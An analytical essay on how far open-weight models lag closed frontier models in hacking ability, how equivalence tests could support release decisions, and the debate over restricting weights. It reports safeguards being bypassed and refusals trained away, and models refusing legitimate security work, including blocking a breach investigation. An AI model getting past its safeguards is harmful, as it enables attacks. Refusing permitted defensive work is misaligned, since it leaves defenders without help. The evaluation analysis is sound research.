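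Open-weight companies can also weaken a model before release or withhold it. Moonshot cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until the weights came out. AISI's December test did not cover building exploits, so it cannot confirm or refute the claimed reduction in hacking skills, but it does show that the model kept considerable skill at attacking networks.

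The lag in general capability is a poor substitute for the lag in the specific skill a decision depends on. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October. An analyst using that index would have forecast no lag in matching Astra's abilities, including the network attack that K3.1 Pro never completed.

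### The wait for ordinary hardware

A model that can be downloaded may still be too large to run at home. GLM-5.3, for example, has about 750 billion parameters, far too many for a personal computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that fit on a single consumer graphics card to match the frontier. According to a copy of the text on Longterm Wiki, an RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

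Epoch AI counted that wait from the closed model, so adding the wait for open weights to it would count those months twice. For Mythos Preview, a wait of 6 to 12 months would end between October 2026 and April 2027. Subtracting the 4.7 months until the release of GLM-5.3's weights leaves a second wait of about one to seven months.

The estimate probably understates the wait. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Two of the estimate's four measures, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, no longer have much headroom at the frontier. The estimate also measures general ability, and small models may take longer to become able to carry out long attacks. Epoch AI's list of its work on open models, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer estimate for consumer hardware.

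The best small model for hacking is still far too large for an RTX 5090. The newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. Epoch AI's limit for the card was 40 billion. Even at four bits per parameter, Flash would need 160 gigabytes of memory, and the card has 32. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* nonetheless predicts that almost anyone with some savings will be able to run Flash day and night, presumably on several cards or a more expensive machine.

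An attacker who rents computing power doesn't need to wait for a model small enough to run on consumer hardware. Each successful K3.1 Pro run on AISI's networks cost about $42 through Moonshot's paid service, and the model refused none of the tasks. The date when a smaller model becomes available matters mainly to people who want to work where no hosting company can see them or cut them off.

### When "no significant difference" is not enough

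Developers who publish weights often argue that a new model adds little risk because people can already download one that is just as capable. The argument is sound if the models are equally capable, but a saturated test can't establish that.

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equal and checks whether the results contradict that assumption, which weak data rarely do. In the earlier example of scores of 99 and 97 out of 100, the difference was not significant, yet the closed model's odds of success could have been thirty times the other model's.

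An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the models are equal. Before seeing any results, the tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The tester then usually calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and accepts equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Drug regulators approve generic medicines this way, requiring the interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's to lie between 80% and 125%.

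AISI's December result shows how much data an equivalence test takes. K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 30% of its attempts and Mythos 5 in 20%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from roughly 22 points in favor of Mythos 5 to 42 points in favor of K3.1 Pro. With a margin of 20 points, the models would fail the equivalence test, even though the difference between them is far from statistically significant. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, a tester would need about 80 attempts by each to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 20 points. AISI acknowledges that its 10 to 12 attempts can't rule out modest differences. The models' average progress, 20 steps and 19, is better evidence that they are close than the number of completed attacks.

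The margin also has to be in the right unit, because a margin in percentage points lets a developer pass by choosing an easy test. Suppose an open-weight model scores 97% and a new model scores 98.9% on a test with 1,000 questions. The gap is 1.9 points, with a 90% interval from 0.9 to 2.9. The models pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, and they would pass it on almost any saturated test, because two scores near the ceiling can't be far apart. In log-odds, the new model leads by 1.0, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6, so the models fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5.

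For a release decision, only one direction matters, since nobody objects if the new model is worse. The test can then run as follows:

1. Choose the baseline, which is the best open-weight model available on a stated date, and tests on which it scores between about 20% and 80%.
2. Set the margin in log-odds and publish it. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 0.3 units is about 1.4 ECI points, which the closed frontier gains in five weeks at 14 points a year.
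3. Work out how many tasks are needed. If both models solve three quarters of the tasks, showing a lead below 0.3 takes at least 320 of them. Fewer will do if the tester compares the models task by task.
4. Give both models equally good elicitation, including extra training on the dangerous skill, because anyone could do the same after release.
5. Find the upper end of the 90% interval for the new model's lead. If it is below the margin, the claim that the model adds little holds for that skill. If it is above, the claim has not been shown, even if the measured lead is zero.

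If two models each solved exactly three quarters of the 70 short tasks that AISI used in July, the upper end of the range for the gap between them would be 0.64 units. The new model could then have almost twice the other's odds of success without the test detecting the difference.

Even a well-run test can miss a large total gain if each developer compares its model only with the latest release. Five models in a row could each be 0.3 units better than the one before and still pass. Together they would raise a 50% success rate to 82%. Also comparing every new model with the same baseline would reveal the total gain.

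### OpenAI's case for gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this question in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the safety case. OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models.

The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. In biology, the retrained model was at most slightly better than the open-weight models already available, and the researchers concluded that it did not substantially advance what such models could do.

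The comparison with o3 is the stronger of the two because OpenAI found a difference rather than failing to find one. OpenAI released o3 in April, 3.6 months before gpt-oss, so the comparison also implies a lag of more than 3.6 months in these skills. But o3's rating covered only its capability. OpenAI could monitor o3's users and withdraw the model, and it gave up both options for gpt-oss.

The second comparison is in effect an equivalence claim without a numerical margin, so readers have to decide for themselves how large an advance would have been substantial. The extra training is the most useful part of the method because it helps evaluators anticipate gains after release. Someone who tested GLM-5.2 only as Z.ai published it would have missed most of what GLM-5.3 could do two months later.

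### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's hacking skills could help attackers as well as defenders, and it released the model in stages. Selected security partners got access first, then paying customers, and Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of testing. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to their knowledge this was the first time a Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

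The result of comparing GLM-5.3 with models already available would have depended on the benchmark. On CyberGym, it beat GLM-5.2 by only 7 points, which could pass for a routine update. On ExploitBench, it beat Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model on that test, by 22 points, and an equivalence test there would almost certainly have rejected the claim that GLM-5.3 added little.

Two weeks is about a tenth of the time that had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It is long enough for partners to look for the worst flaws in their own software but too short for most organizations to install the fixes. Z.ai also used the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues still bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Their employer sells a competing closed model, but the result is unsurprising because anyone with the weights can train the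 refusals away.

Some evidence also supports the defensive case. Axios reports that Z.ai credits its models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and that it offered free scans to open-source maintainers. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organizations to register before using the models that are best at attacks, and have set no end date for that rule. Z.ai's partners had special access for two weeks, while Anthropic's had it for months.

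### The cost of an error in each direction

A lag estimate can be wrong in either direction, and the consequences depend on its use:

| Error | In a forecast of spread | In a decision to release weights |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated lag is too short | Defenders hurry and spend more than they need to | A developer publishes a model that adds more risk than it thought |
| The estimated lag is too long | Attackers get the capability before defenders are ready | A developer withholds a model that would have added little risk |

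Saturated tests make the lag look too short. For defenders, underestimating the lag is less harmful than overestimating it. A hospital that planned its repairs around the seven-month forecast for Mythos Preview, for example, would have finished ten weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were due. In a release decision, underestimating the lag is the more dangerous mistake, because it can lead a developer to publish a model too early, and publication, unlike withholding, cannot be reversed.

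That asymmetry is the best argument for restriction. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI adds that attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark. Closed models also have flaws, but their developers can fix them. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

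Advocates of open release argue that withholding models also harms people, though those victims are harder to see. When OpenAI's models were involved in a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Hugging Face staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the American models' guardrails blocked their requests. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a defense that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks that is overstated. AISI warns about the risks of open models but also lists benefits that closed models can't match, including private hosting, a model that no provider can alter or withdraw, and safety research that needs the weights.

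Restriction also faces a practical objection. Interconnects argues that a ban can't work, because training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of customers. If the United States banned open models above some size, another country would publish them and they would reach American users with less oversight. This argument is persuasive against a permanent ban by one country but weaker against a delay, since defenders found thousands of flaws in the months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

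Whether those months prevented a disaster is in dispute. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an argument Lambert made in the autumn, that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible harm. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is now nervous about it, and thinks "fine" may be the wrong word given the expensive repairs ahead.

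Lambert usefully treats the warnings as a forecast that events can prove wrong, but neither side has specified what result would settle the question. A rise in disclosed flaws can't settle it, because defenders report flaws too, and many of them use closed models. Defenders had also spent almost five months on repairs before GLM-5.3's release, so its first months provide little evidence of what effect the same weights would have had in April. Better evidence would be the number of successful attacks that investigators trace to open-weight models, compared with the number that used closed ones.

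### What the US framework covers

In 2026, the White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web wrote in August that the framework reportedly did not yet cover open-weight models. Under those terms, a developer that planned to publish weights had no federal review to pass, and a Chinese developer would have had little reason to volunteer for one. Axios reported the same month that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

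Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's AI rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

CAISI tests open-weight models only once it can get them. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September, almost three weeks after the date Z.ai had set for releasing the weights.
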